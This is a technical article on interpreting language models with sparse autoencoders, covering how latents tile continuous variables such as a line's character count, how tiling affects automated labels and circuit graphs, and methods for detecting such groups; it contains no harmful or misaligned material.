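# Labeling features and tracing circuits when a network's features lie on manifolds

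## Latents, labels and circuit graphs when the variable is continuous

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts, called latents, that a person can name. Researchers describe the latents in plain words and then use them to work out how the model reached an output. The method suits things that are either present or absent, such as a mention of a particular city. But a language model also has to track continuous quantities, such as a temperature or the number of characters so far on a line. An SAE often splits such a quantity into many latents, each of which responds to a narrow range of values.

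### Activations and dictionaries

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer.

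A single coordinate of such a vector, a neuron, is rarely easy to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more things than it has neurons, by giving each thing its own direction in activation space instead of its own coordinate. An SAE tries to find those directions. It approximates an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

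$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, a vector of length one, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the latent's activation value on that input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The encoder computes the activation values with a linear map followed by a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so no latent can be negative. The decoder adds up the directions. Together the directions form a dictionary, and it is usually far larger than the layer: Bricken and colleagues went up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

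With that many directions, countless combinations would rebuild the same vector, so training uses sparsity to choose between them. It minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, commonly a constant times the sum of the activation values (an L1 penalty). A stricter variant, TopK, keeps exactly $k$ latents active on every input. BatchTopK, which *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares with TopK, keeps $k$ active on average over a training batch.

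Transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to SAEs, are important for tracing circuits. A transcoder imitates an MLP using a wider layer in which few units are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to follow computations through MLPs. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) defines a crosscoder as reading from and writing to several layers, so one latent can represent a feature that persists through much of the network.

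### Labels and graphs

Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so language models do the labeling. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the SAE over ten million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they give an explainer model 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens and their strengths marked, and the explainer writes a description. A scorer model then uses the description to make predictions about other passages. In detection, it identifies which passages activate the latent, and in fuzzing, which passages have the activating tokens correctly marked. In simulation, an older test that takes more compute, it predicts the activation value at every token.

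The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages that activated a latent most strongly, the descriptions were concise and specific but missed much of what activated it. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths could make the description too broad to be useful. Automated pipelines of this kind are still the predominant way to evaluate interpretability in practice, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which also cites earlier findings that the scoring can reward misleading descriptions.

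The other use of latents is tracing. An attribution graph is a map, usually for one prompt, of which latents influenced which others on the way to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This transcoder stands in for the model's own MLPs. The nodes of the graph are active latents, input tokens, candidate outputs and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to rebuild. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target latent $t$ has the weight

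$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation value of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly its decoder directions feed the target's encoder. To keep these effects linear, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at the values they had on the prompt. The incoming edges of a latent then add up exactly to its input. The price is that the graph cannot explain why an attention head attended where it did.

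In these graphs, around a hundred latents are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while reducing the behavior explained by about 20%, but this often still leaves hundreds of nodes. The researchers then merge similar nodes by hand into supernodes. For example, on a prompt that asks for an acronym, three latents respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters, so the researchers merge the three into one supernode. Since the transcoder may not work the way the model does, the graph is a hypothesis, which they test by changing activations in the original model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a release that lets anyone produce such graphs for popular open-weight models.

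Labeling and tracing both treat the single latent as the unit of explanation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the ideal behind this as one latent per concept and one concept per latent, for a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. That level is hard to state when the variable is continuous, because the concept could be "the number of characters on this line" or "about 45 characters on this line".

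### A character count on ten latents

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest worked case. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model has to track how many characters it has passed since the last line break, a number that is not given in its input. The researchers computed the mean activation of each of a crosscoder's 10 million latents at every count from 1 to 150. A latent's tuning curve is its mean activation plotted against the value of a variable. Ten latents had smooth tuning curves that changed strongly with the count. One of them is active from roughly 35 to 55 characters and another from roughly 45 to 65, so both are active at 50. At most counts about two of the ten are active, and the ranges get wider as the count rises.

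This arrangement, in which many latents each respond to a limited and usually overlapping range of a variable, is called tiling. Here the latents tile a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each count and found that six dimensions hold 95% of the variation among the resulting 150 vectors. In those six dimensions, the averages trace a twisting curve, a little like a helix, from low counts to high ones. A feature manifold is a low-dimensional, usually curved set of activation vectors along which a variable changes smoothly. This one has a single intrinsic dimension, the count, but bends through six. No one has established that real activations meet the strict geometric definition of a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the name "partly convention" and "partly hope", and leave open whether the definition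 holds.

The model represents the character count along a curve through six dimensions, which keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighboring counts distinguishable. To tell 41 characters from 42, the gap between their vectors has to exceed the noise. Fitting 150 such gaps along a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps. A linear regression recovers the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but a fit that good doesn't guarantee that neighboring counts can be told apart.

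The ten latents preserve this curve. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from those latents alone, the result closely followed the original, with mild kinks near the decoder directions, as when short line segments approximate a smooth curve. The ten activation values and the position on the curve therefore describe the same thing. The open question is which description a person sees when reading labels or graphs.

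### Why sparsity rewards tiling

A circle is the simplest closed curve that shows the pressure toward narrow latents. Suppose a dictionary with $n$ evenly spaced decoder directions represents points on the unit circle, and only one latent, with a non-negative value, can be active at a time. A point at angle $\theta$ from the nearest direction is best approximated by $\cos\theta$ times that direction, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where $\theta = \pi/n$ and the squared error is $\sin^2(\pi/n)$.

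If two latents can be active at once, four directions (right, up, left, down) rebuild every point exactly, because any point on the circle is a non-negative amount of one horizontal direction plus a non-negative amount of one vertical one. More directions cannot reduce the error further, but they can lower an L1 penalty. When the two nearest latents rebuild a point exactly, their activations sum to at most $1/\cos(\pi/n)$, which decreases as $n$ grows.

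| Directions on the circle | Worst squared error, one active | Worst squared error, two active | Largest sum of activation values, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 24 | 0.017 | 0 | 1.01 |

The circle is the same in every row, so the latents' arcs narrow because of the limit on how many latents can be active. When only one can be active, the only way to reduce the error is to add latents that each cover a narrower arc. A limit of two removes that reason for narrower arcs. An L1 penalty also favors them, but more weakly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on this same circle, using 4, 8 and 24 latents, and the total loss fell slightly as the tiling got finer.

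Latents tile the character count curve even though about two are active at a time, because the curve bends through six dimensions. A circle lies in a plane, and two active directions are enough to reach any point in a plane. No single pair can follow the count curve from end to end, so a different pair is active on each stretch. An SAE may allow dozens of active latents per token, but these must also represent everything else about the token.

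Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In capture, one small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, as the four directions span the circle. In shattering, nearly disjoint latents partition it, as happens on the circle with one active latent. In dilution, many redundant and overlapping latents share it. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. When they trained SAEs on synthetic shapes, raising the number of active latents moved the result from shattering to capture and then to dilution, so allowing more active latents helps only up to a point.

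Tiling may well be less common than the circle suggests, because every point on the circle has the same length, while real activations also vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about two per dimension, probably one for each sign, as in the four-direction solution. They consider this setting more realistic, but they do not settle which case real networks resemble, and they are unsure what happens on curves that ripple through many dimensions. The count curve is one such curve. It has ten latents in six dimensions, which is fewer than two per dimension, so the number of latents alone would not have revealed the tiling, but the tuning curves did.

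A bigger dictionary does not necessarily divide the variable into narrower ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found latents with very similar ranges, a result they call "in some sense canonical". They did see some further splitting, with three latents that all cover about 20 to 45 characters but respond differently to line width.

### Two claims to test

If a latent responds only to a narrow range of a continuous variable, a label for that range can be accurate and score well even when the variable appears nowhere in the full list of labels. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from the open model Llama 3.1 8B, where one latent on a temperature manifold is labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another has a label about extreme heat. Both labels may be accurate for their own end of the temperature scale, but neither refers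 to the scale itself.

An example like this makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show how often the pattern occurs or whether such labels score highly. The labels may also be inaccurate even about the range. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports hill-shaped tuning curves for position in open models, along with automatic labels that often miss what these latents do in counting. Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble when they read examples themselves. They saw dozens of latents that were vaguely about newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on synthetic text with controlled line widths.

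The other claim is that a circuit graph splits a computation on one continuous variable into many nodes and edges. A graph covers one prompt, and only about two of the ten character-count latents are active at a given token, so the extra nodes accumulate across tokens and across the other variables in the computation, such as line width. The nodes also change between prompts, so the same comparison at 40 characters and at 120 uses different latents and can look like two different circuits. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax, meaning the needless complication of a true description that misses existing structure. They do not consider the latent graph wrong, and they doubt they would have understood the mechanism without it, since their first attempt, with only probes and interventions, went poorly.

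Many similar nodes can also appear for other reasons. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. Each latent was active on only some of the prompts, although no continuous variable was obviously involved.

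## Checking whether a group of latents divides up one variable

The ten character-count latents are hard to find in a dictionary of 10 million because nothing in it links one latent to another. The researchers linked them using tuning curves, but only because they already suspected that the latents followed the character count. Checking for tiling is fairly routine when someone can name the variable, and much less reliable otherwise.

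### Sweeping a known variable

For a known variable, the check has five steps.

1. Build texts in which the variable takes every value of interest while everything else about the text changes independently of it.
2. Run the model and the dictionary on these texts. At every token, record the variable's value and each latent's activation value.
3. Average each latent's activations separately for every value of the variable. This gives its tuning curve.
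4. Rank the latents by how much their tuning curves vary, and plot the curves of the highest-ranked ones.
5. Rebuild the activations from those latents alone, and compare the result with the full activations.

If $S_v$ is the set of tokens at which the variable has the value $v$, the tuning curve of latent $j$ is

$$\tau_j(v) = \frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{\mathbf{x} \in S_v} f_j(\mathbf{x})$$

and the ranking uses the variance of $\tau_j(v)$ across the values $v$. Correlation would be a poor substitute. A latent that is active only in the middle of a line has a correlation near zero with the character count, although it carries a lot of information about it. Variance has its own bias, toward latents with large activation values. Dividing each latent's activations by their maximum, as Gurnee and colleagues do, removes it.

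T-Tech's researchers ran this check on open models in February 2026, using the character count as the variable. They took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them into lines of at most 150 characters, and recorded for each token how many characters had passed since the last inserted break. They trained a linear probe (a regression that predicts the count from the activations) at every layer and chose to examine the layer with the highest $R^2$. They also averaged the activations at each position in the line and measured how much of the variation among these averages fit into three dimensions.

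| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variation in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

A low $R^2$ does not justify ending the search. The Gemma 3 models put 64% to 75% of line breaks in the right place, so they must track line length, yet the best probe for the 4B model reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.49. The model may represent line length along a curve that no straight line fits well.

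Three of the models had public SAEs: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2. In all three, the peaks of the 20 highest-ranked latents covered almost the whole range from 0 to 149. For example, the fourth-ranked latent in Llama peaked near position 62, and the fifth in Gemma near 69. GPT-2's curves were less clean and leaned toward the ends of the line.

A wide spread of peaks is weak evidence, since 20 latents whose tuning curves were pure noise would also peak all over the line. The smooth hill shapes are stronger evidence, as is the last step of the check, in which T-Tech's researchers projected the average activation at each position onto the space spanned by the selected latents' decoder directions. For Llama and Gemma, the projected curve nearly matched the original in the first five principal components, while GPT-2 had visible gaps. This test is easier to pass than the one Gurnee and colleagues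 used. A projection can combine the directions in any amounts, including negative ones that an SAE never produces, so it shows only that the curve lies in the space they span. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the latents' actual activation values, which shows that the latents reproduce it as they actually fire.

These texts also don't show whether a latent responds to the character count or to the space remaining, because every line had the same maximum width. A token 60 characters into a line always had about 90 characters left, so both kinds of latent would have the same hill-shaped curve. Gurnee and colleagues separated the two quantities by wrapping their texts at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters, and found different latents for each quantity.

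### Variables that divide cleanly and variables that don't

The character count could be an unusually tidy case. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) applied much the same check to other ordered variables: how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of Python is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, but the evidence on tiling comes only from the Gemma models because Qwen3 4B had no public SAEs.

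For each variable, they took the 20 latents whose tuning curves varied most, leaving out any latent active on fewer than 5% of tokens. They called a latent selective if its curve's peak was more than three times the curve's mean, and monotonic if its curve only rose or only fell. The table gives the counts at whichever of four layers had the largest number of selective latents.

| Variable | Values | Selective, 2B | Monotonic, 2B | Selective, 9B | Monotonic, 9B |
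|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation level | 0–5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that latents divide up bracket depth cleanly, divide up indentation and table rows only weakly, and do not divide up order of magnitude. For indentation and rows, most of the selective latents respond to the lowest value (no indentation, or the first row) instead of being spread across the range.

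The result for order of magnitude is the most useful one because it shows that counting latents can mislead and that the plots are needed. In the smaller model, the selective latents have erratic curves that don't form an ordered family, so the plots don't support tiling. A count of narrow latents would suggest tiling, because more than half of the top latents are selective. The absence of monotonic latents doesn't settle the question, since the hill-shaped latents of a perfect tiling aren't monotonic either.

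Counts are also hard to compare between variables. With six indentation levels, a latent that is equally active at two neighboring values and inactive elsewhere peaks at exactly three times its mean, so it just fails the test. With fifteen table rows, such a latent peaks at 7.5 times its mean and passes easily. The 5% rule also makes tiling harder to detect, because a latent that responds only to one rare value may never reach the threshold.

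The evidence for bracket depth is weaker than the table suggests. In Gemma 2 2B, the average activations at depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 is clearly separate. A single principal component explains more than 90% of the variation among the averages. Bassi and Tomar interpret this as a one-dimensional manifold, but a simple contrast between "outside any bracket" and "inside one" would produce much the same number. Their probe for depth was right on at least 99% of its training examples but only 53% to 57% of new ones. The three tuning curves they plot are a sharp detector for depth 0, a steadily rising curve and a peak at the maximum depth, so they show no latent that peaks at a middle depth. They also describe table columns as tiled, but don't include columns in their counts of latents.

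Bassi and Tomar suggest, in an explanation they call tentative, that a variable tiles cleanly when the model can read it off the current token, and less cleanly when the model has to combine information from several positions. The character count does not fit this explanation, because it depends on every token since the last line break and still has the cleanest tiling reported so far. For now, the only reliable way to learn whether a given variable tiles is to plot it.

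A latent can have high variance and a narrow range without belonging to any one variable's group. In Gemma 2 2B, four latents ranked among the top 20 for more than one variable. All four responded mainly to the value zero, and they seem to detect the beginning of any kind of structure. Running the check on a second, unrelated variable is a simple way to catch such latents.

### Finding a group when no one has named the variable

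Without a variable there are no values to average over, so the grouping has to come from how latents activate together. Bhalla and colleagues give the fullest treatment of this problem, and they begin by making capture precise. Suppose a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ fits inside a flat space of $k$ dimensions, once the constant offset is removed. A dictionary captures it to precision $\varepsilon$ if one fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ latents satisfies

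$$\Big\|\mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $k$ is the embedding dimension, which can be larger than the number of variables. A circle has one variable and an embedding dimension of two, a helix has one and three, and the torus in their experiments has two and four. Shattering and dilution both fall short of capture, because no single group of $k$ latents is enough. (The definition is a little strict for latents that cannot be negative. The four-direction solution for the circle uses two opposite pairs for two dimensions, which is capture in spirit but breaks the limit.)

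Researchers tested these ideas on synthetic data, where the true manifolds are known. They built 48 manifolds, six each of eight kinds: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments. They placed each one at random in a 128-dimensional space and rescaled them all to the same typical length so that large shapes would not dominate training. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. For each manifold, they picked the decoder directions that explained it best, one at a time, and measured how well the first $k$ reconstructed it.

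This score was highest with about 4 active latents and declined on both sides. That peak is puzzling because the shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so representing four of them together takes about ten active latents, and a limit of four leaves only one per shape. The cleanest grouping of latents by manifold, using the method described below, appeared with about 8 to 16 active latents, which is more consistent with that estimate. The benchmark is good evidence that the number of active latents changes how a dictionary represents a manifold, but it does not establish which number to use.

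Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with either 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They compared the SAEs on manifolds for variables such as temperature, age, day of the week, year and color. Adding latents to the group kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold until the number of latents was well past the manifold's embedding dimension. They conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds instead of capturing them. Picking latents one at a time may miss a smaller group that would work, so the result is best read as an upper limit on the size of the group needed.

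The tuning curves for years show that a latent can help divide up a variable even if its curve has several peaks. Most of the SAEs had some latents that respond to the last digit of the year, and so are active once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Identifying a year requires combining the two kinds. A search limited to latents with one narrow range would miss the last-digit latents.

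The prompts were very uniform, though. The temperature prompts were 150 versions of one sentence, "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside", which differed only in the number. A latent that responds to the number 50 in any context would look the same on these prompts as a latent for 50 degrees. Repeating the sweep with sentences in which the same numbers are prices or page numbers would separate the two. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving activations along the manifolds changed the model's output smoothly. This is some evidence that the model uses the manifolds, but it concerns each curve as a whole and not what any single latent responds to.

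### Couplings between latents

To group latents without a known variable, Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The method ignores how strongly a latent is active and asks only whether it is. Each latent $i$ gets a value $s_i$ of $+1$ if it is active on a token and $-1$ if it is not, and the model gives every pattern of active latents a probability whose logarithm is a simple sum:

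$$\log p(\mathbf{s}) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i\,s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to one. The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$ once the model has taken all the other latents into account. Its meaning is easiest to see in the odds that latent $i$ is active, given the state of every other latent:

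$$\log \frac{p(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest})}{p(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j$$

When latent $j$ switches from inactive to active, the right-hand side changes by $4J_{ij}$. A coupling of 0.5 therefore multiplies the odds that latent $i$ is active by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor. If the coupling is zero, knowing the state of latent $j$ doesn't help predict latent $i$ once the states of the other latents are known.

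Couplings are preferable to plain correlations because they can correct for the influence of other latents. A temperature latent and a rain latent may often be active together because both topics come up in weather reports. If the dictionary also has a latent for weather reports, the model can attribute the overlap to that latent, and the coupling between temperature and rain shrinks. The model can only correct for things that have a latent, so a shared topic missing from the dictionary will still look like a direct link.

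Computing the probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible pattern of latents, which is infeasible for a dictionary of realistic size. The researchers instead use the formula for the odds to choose the couplings that best predict each latent from all the others, with a penalty that pushes weak couplings to zero. They then run a standard community-detection algorithm to find sets of latents with strong links to each other and weak links to other latents. The algorithm uses the absolute size of the couplings because two latents that exclude each other may well tile the same variable. Finally, they check whether a few principal components account for most of the activity in each group, as they should if the group represents something low-dimensional.

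The grouping ignores the sign of the couplings, but the sign helps show how the group represents its manifold. In capture, the same latents are active everywhere on the manifold, so the couplings are mostly positive. In shattering, each latent has its own region, so the couplings are mostly negative. Dilution gives a mixture, because couplings are positive between latents that share a region and negative between latents in different regions. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in a group, which gives a value from −1 (all negative) to +1 (all positive), and combine this average with the size of the group.

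The character-count latents show that the boundaries between these categories can be unclear. Ten latents make 45 pairs. If the nine pairs of neighbors have positive couplings and the other 36 have negative ones, the average sign is $(9 - 36)/45 = -0.6$. This could count as shattering or dilution, depending on the threshold. Ten latents is also not many more than capture would allow in six dimensions.

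Negative couplings also take a lot of data to detect. Suppose two latents are each active on one token in a thousand. If they were unrelated, they would both be active on about one token in a million, so finding no overlap in a million tokens is hardly evidence that they exclude each other. Narrow tiles of an uncommon variable have this problem because they are rarely active. Using text in which the variable comes up often would help, but that requires some idea of what the variable is.

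### Why similar directions are not enough

Bhalla and colleagues argue that grouping latents by comparing their decoder directions will often fail. The members of a group share a pattern of activity, which their directions need not reflect. Latents that capture a manifold may be nearly at right angles to one another, because that is an efficient way to span a space, and latents that tile separate stretches of a curve don't have to point the same way. Engels and colleagues had earlier looked for multidimensional features by clustering latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity, which looks easier because it needs no activations.

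They compared five measures of similarity: decoder cosine similarity, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, the correlation of activation values, pointwise mutual information (how much more often two latents coincide than chance predicts), and Ising couplings. The couplings and the conditional probability separated the manifolds most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them.

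But the comparison was small, covering three manifolds (colors, days and temperature) with three latents each. Only nine of the 36 pairs of latents belonged together. The researchers also used the known variables to choose the nine latents. Sorting nine latents already known to belong to one of the three manifolds is much easier than finding them among 32,768. The result shows that cosine similarity can fail, but not how often it does.

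Grouping latents by cosine similarity might partly succeed for the character count. Gurnee and colleagues found that neighboring latents on the curve have similar directions, latents further apart have negative cosine similarity, and still more distant ones have positive similarity again. A method that links each latent to its nearest neighbors could follow the curve from one end to the other, while one that requires all members of a group to be alike would split it up. Computing cosine similarity takes little compute, so it is worth trying as a way to find candidate groups, as long as low similarity does not count against a group.

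The Ising method recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias in one of the Llama SAEs. It also found a group that no one had looked for, which seems to follow the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These examples show that the method can find real structure in a language model, but not how many manifolds it misses or how many of its groups are spurious. Bhalla and colleagues describe the method as a workaround. They place current SAEs under dilution, where the couplings are mixed and groups are hardest to separate. So a group found this way is best treated as a guess at a variable. Once someone has read enough examples to name the variable, the five-step check can test that guess on new text.

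### Are the ranges arbitrary?

A tuning curve describes a latent in one trained dictionary. If another dictionary for the same layer divided the character count in different places, a label such as "35 to 55 characters" could accurately describe the first dictionary's latent, even though the range depended on how that dictionary happened to be trained.

Michaud and colleagues offer a reason to expect that ranges will depend at least on the size of the dictionary. They treat training as a budget problem. A dictionary has $N$ latents to distribute among the features of the data. Feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it gets $n_i$ latents, so the best dictionary minimizes

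$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

A feature that is simply present or absent needs only one latent, and a second would not reduce the loss. With a manifold, the loss may keep falling as more latents divide it into smaller pieces. If the manifold is common enough, a tenth or hundredth latent for it may reduce the total loss more than a first latent for a rare feature.

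They model how this changes as dictionaries grow by assuming that both quantities follow power laws, with $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that frequencies fall off quickly from common features to rare ones, and a small $\beta$ means that extra tiles keep helping for a long time. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because common manifolds keep absorbing latents. With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would yield only about six times as many discovered features. In one of their simulations, a dictionary of 100 million latents yielded only 3 million discovered features because a single common manifold took up so many of the latents.

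Those two exponents are their own rough estimates, the first from how language models improve with size and the second from SAEs trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. They do not claim that real SAEs behave this way, and their experiments with points of varying length are evidence against it, because extra latents soon stopped helping. They also looked for direct signs of very fine tiling in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Such tiling should give neighboring latents almost identical decoder directions, but very few latents had a neighbor that close. In some of the SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbor, and in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbors were never active.

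This finding is evidence only against extremely fine tiling. When $n$ latents are evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine similarity between neighbors is $\cos(2\pi/n)$, which exceeds 0.97 only if $n$ is at least 26. With eight latents it is 0.71, so the test would not detect a moderate tiling like that of the character count.

Gurnee and colleagues call the division of the character count "canonical" because crosscoders of three sizes produced much the same division, with similar widening of the ranges toward the end of the line and a similar arrangement of decoder directions. They present this as evidence that larger crosscoders do not divide the count ever more finely in this setting.

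Their result is compatible with the scaling model, which predicts finer tiles only where extra latents keep reducing the loss. On the character count manifold, extra latents may soon stop doing so. The comparison covers only three dictionary sizes and one variable in one network, so we can't conclude from it what would happen with a much larger dictionary or in other cases. It is still the best evidence available because it compares the ranges directly.

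Of the three latents that share the range from about 20 to 45 characters, one is active at every line width, another is more active on long lines, and the third is more active near the end of the line. The additional latents represent a second variable instead of dividing the character count more finely. Their tuning curves would look nearly identical if averaged over all widths, and texts with only one line width, such as T-Tech's, wouldn't show what distinguishes them. When several latents share a range, plotting their activity against two variables at once is a good next step.

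Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line fixes the ranges, since the count begins at zero and the first latent has to begin there too. If they are right, variables without a natural end point should behave differently. On a perfect circle, rotating all the directions by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so two training runs could divide the circle at different places and do equally well. This might happen with hues or times of day, although uneven data could also fix the ranges, and no one seems to have checked.

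### What changes between training runs

Another test is to compare dictionaries that differ only in their random initialization. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, with different seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent there. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In SAEs with an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents, 81% of latents were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but reconstruction was worse.

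Together, the directions of the unstable latents spanned much the same space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in a synthetic model with 80 features that each had their own direction and 20 that shared a plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs kept finding the plane but divided it up differently from run to run.

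The evidence from GPT-2 does not establish that the unstable latents are the tiles on a manifold. These latents span a space with an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's, which is hundreds of dimensions, compared with six for the character count. Most of them respond to rare surface patterns, such as particular word fragments, and not to anything obviously continuous.

By contrast, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with many close neighbors were more likely to reappear than isolated ones in TopK SAEs on the small model Pythia 70M. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate the directions. Crowding, measured as the average cosine similarity to the ten nearest latents, was the best single predictor of stability among the six they tried.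 The share of stable latents fell from 64% when 64 latents could be active to 3% when 256 could.

However, matching latents by direction can miss large shifts in the ranges they cover. If four latents are evenly spaced on a circle, a second run could shift every range by half the distance between neighbors, and all four would still count as stable. This is the largest possible mismatch, but it leaves each direction only 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, which passes the threshold of 0.7. Lim and colleagues checked for a version of this problem by measuring whether matched latents are active on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.90, and it was 0.95 for the most crowded latents, so large shifts cannot be common among them. But Lim and colleagues did not separate out latents that tile a known variable, and crowded regions may consist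 mostly of related concepts with no continuous variable behind them.

Bhalla and colleagues come closest to comparing whole groups of latents. They found that decoder directions matched poorly across SAEs of different types, and activations on random text matched only slightly better. When they restricted the comparison to points on a particular manifold, the activations agreed closely. So different dictionaries seem to preserve the same curve even when their individual latents differ. This suggests that a statement about a group is more likely to hold in another dictionary than a statement about one of its members.

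For a particular variable, comparing dictionaries of different sizes can often settle whether the latents' ranges come from the model or from the dictionary. Gemma Scope includes several dictionary sizes for the same layer, and computing tuning curves in each of them takes little more work than computing them in one. If the latents peak at similar values and have similarly wide ranges across dictionaries, the ranges probably come from the model. If not, the variable may still be real, but the cut points come from the dictionary.

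## Why label scores stay high on narrow ranges

Low scores from automated labeling mostly can't reveal which latents divide up one variable, because each score compares one label with one latent, largely on text in which the variable never comes up. A label that names a narrow range can score very well, and so can a label that misses the variable altogether.

### How the scores work

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier, a rule for separating passages that activate a latent from those that don't. In detection, the scorer model gets the label and five passages in random order, with nothing marked, and outputs 1 or 0 for each passage. The score is the share of correct outputs. When they compared labeling methods, they tested each latent on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 randomly drawn passages that don't activate it.

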